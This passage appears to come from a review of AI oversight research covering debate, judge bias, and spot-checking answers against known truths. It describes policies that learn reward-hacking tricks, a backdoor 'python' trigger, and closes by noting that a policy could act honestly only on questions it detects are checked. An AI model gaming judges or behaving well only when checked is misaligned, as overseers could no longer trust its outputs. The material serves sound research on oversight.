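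The protocol is so far only theoretical, and later work from the institute is more doubtful about debate in general. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate may fail on open-ended research because it has no good way to combine evidence that shares the same errors. Results with human judges may also overstate the benefit of oversight. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple forms of oversight seemed to help people, and concluded that the people probably knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

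### A few known answers

An answer key doesn't share a judge's biases, and even occasional use of one can help a lot. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their school mathematics experiment but showed the judge the true answer on a small share of questions. Accuracy stayed stable through long training when the share was 10% and slipped only slightly when it was 1%. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect judge on one training step in ten, which rescued policies from mild errors but not from the "python" trigger.

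A simple calculation suggests why so little can be enough. Suppose a trick earns $\delta$ more than honest work on ordinary questions and $L$ less on the checked share $f$. The trick stops paying when

$$fL > (1-f)\,\delta$$

If 1% of questions are checked and a trick loses 1 point when caught, the checks cancel the trick only if it gains less than about 0.01. Rentschler and Roberts' checks could cancel larger gains because their reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would call the answer correct. If a judge that can see the true answer puts that probability at 0.01%, the reward is about −9 instead of nearly 0, and checking 1% of questions cancels a gain of up to 0.09. The researchers themselves suggest that the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from shifting.

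The calculation assumes the policy can't tell which questions are checked. In this experiment, only the judge saw the true answer. If the only checked questions were the easy ones with known answers, a policy could learn to be honest on those and use the trick on the rest.
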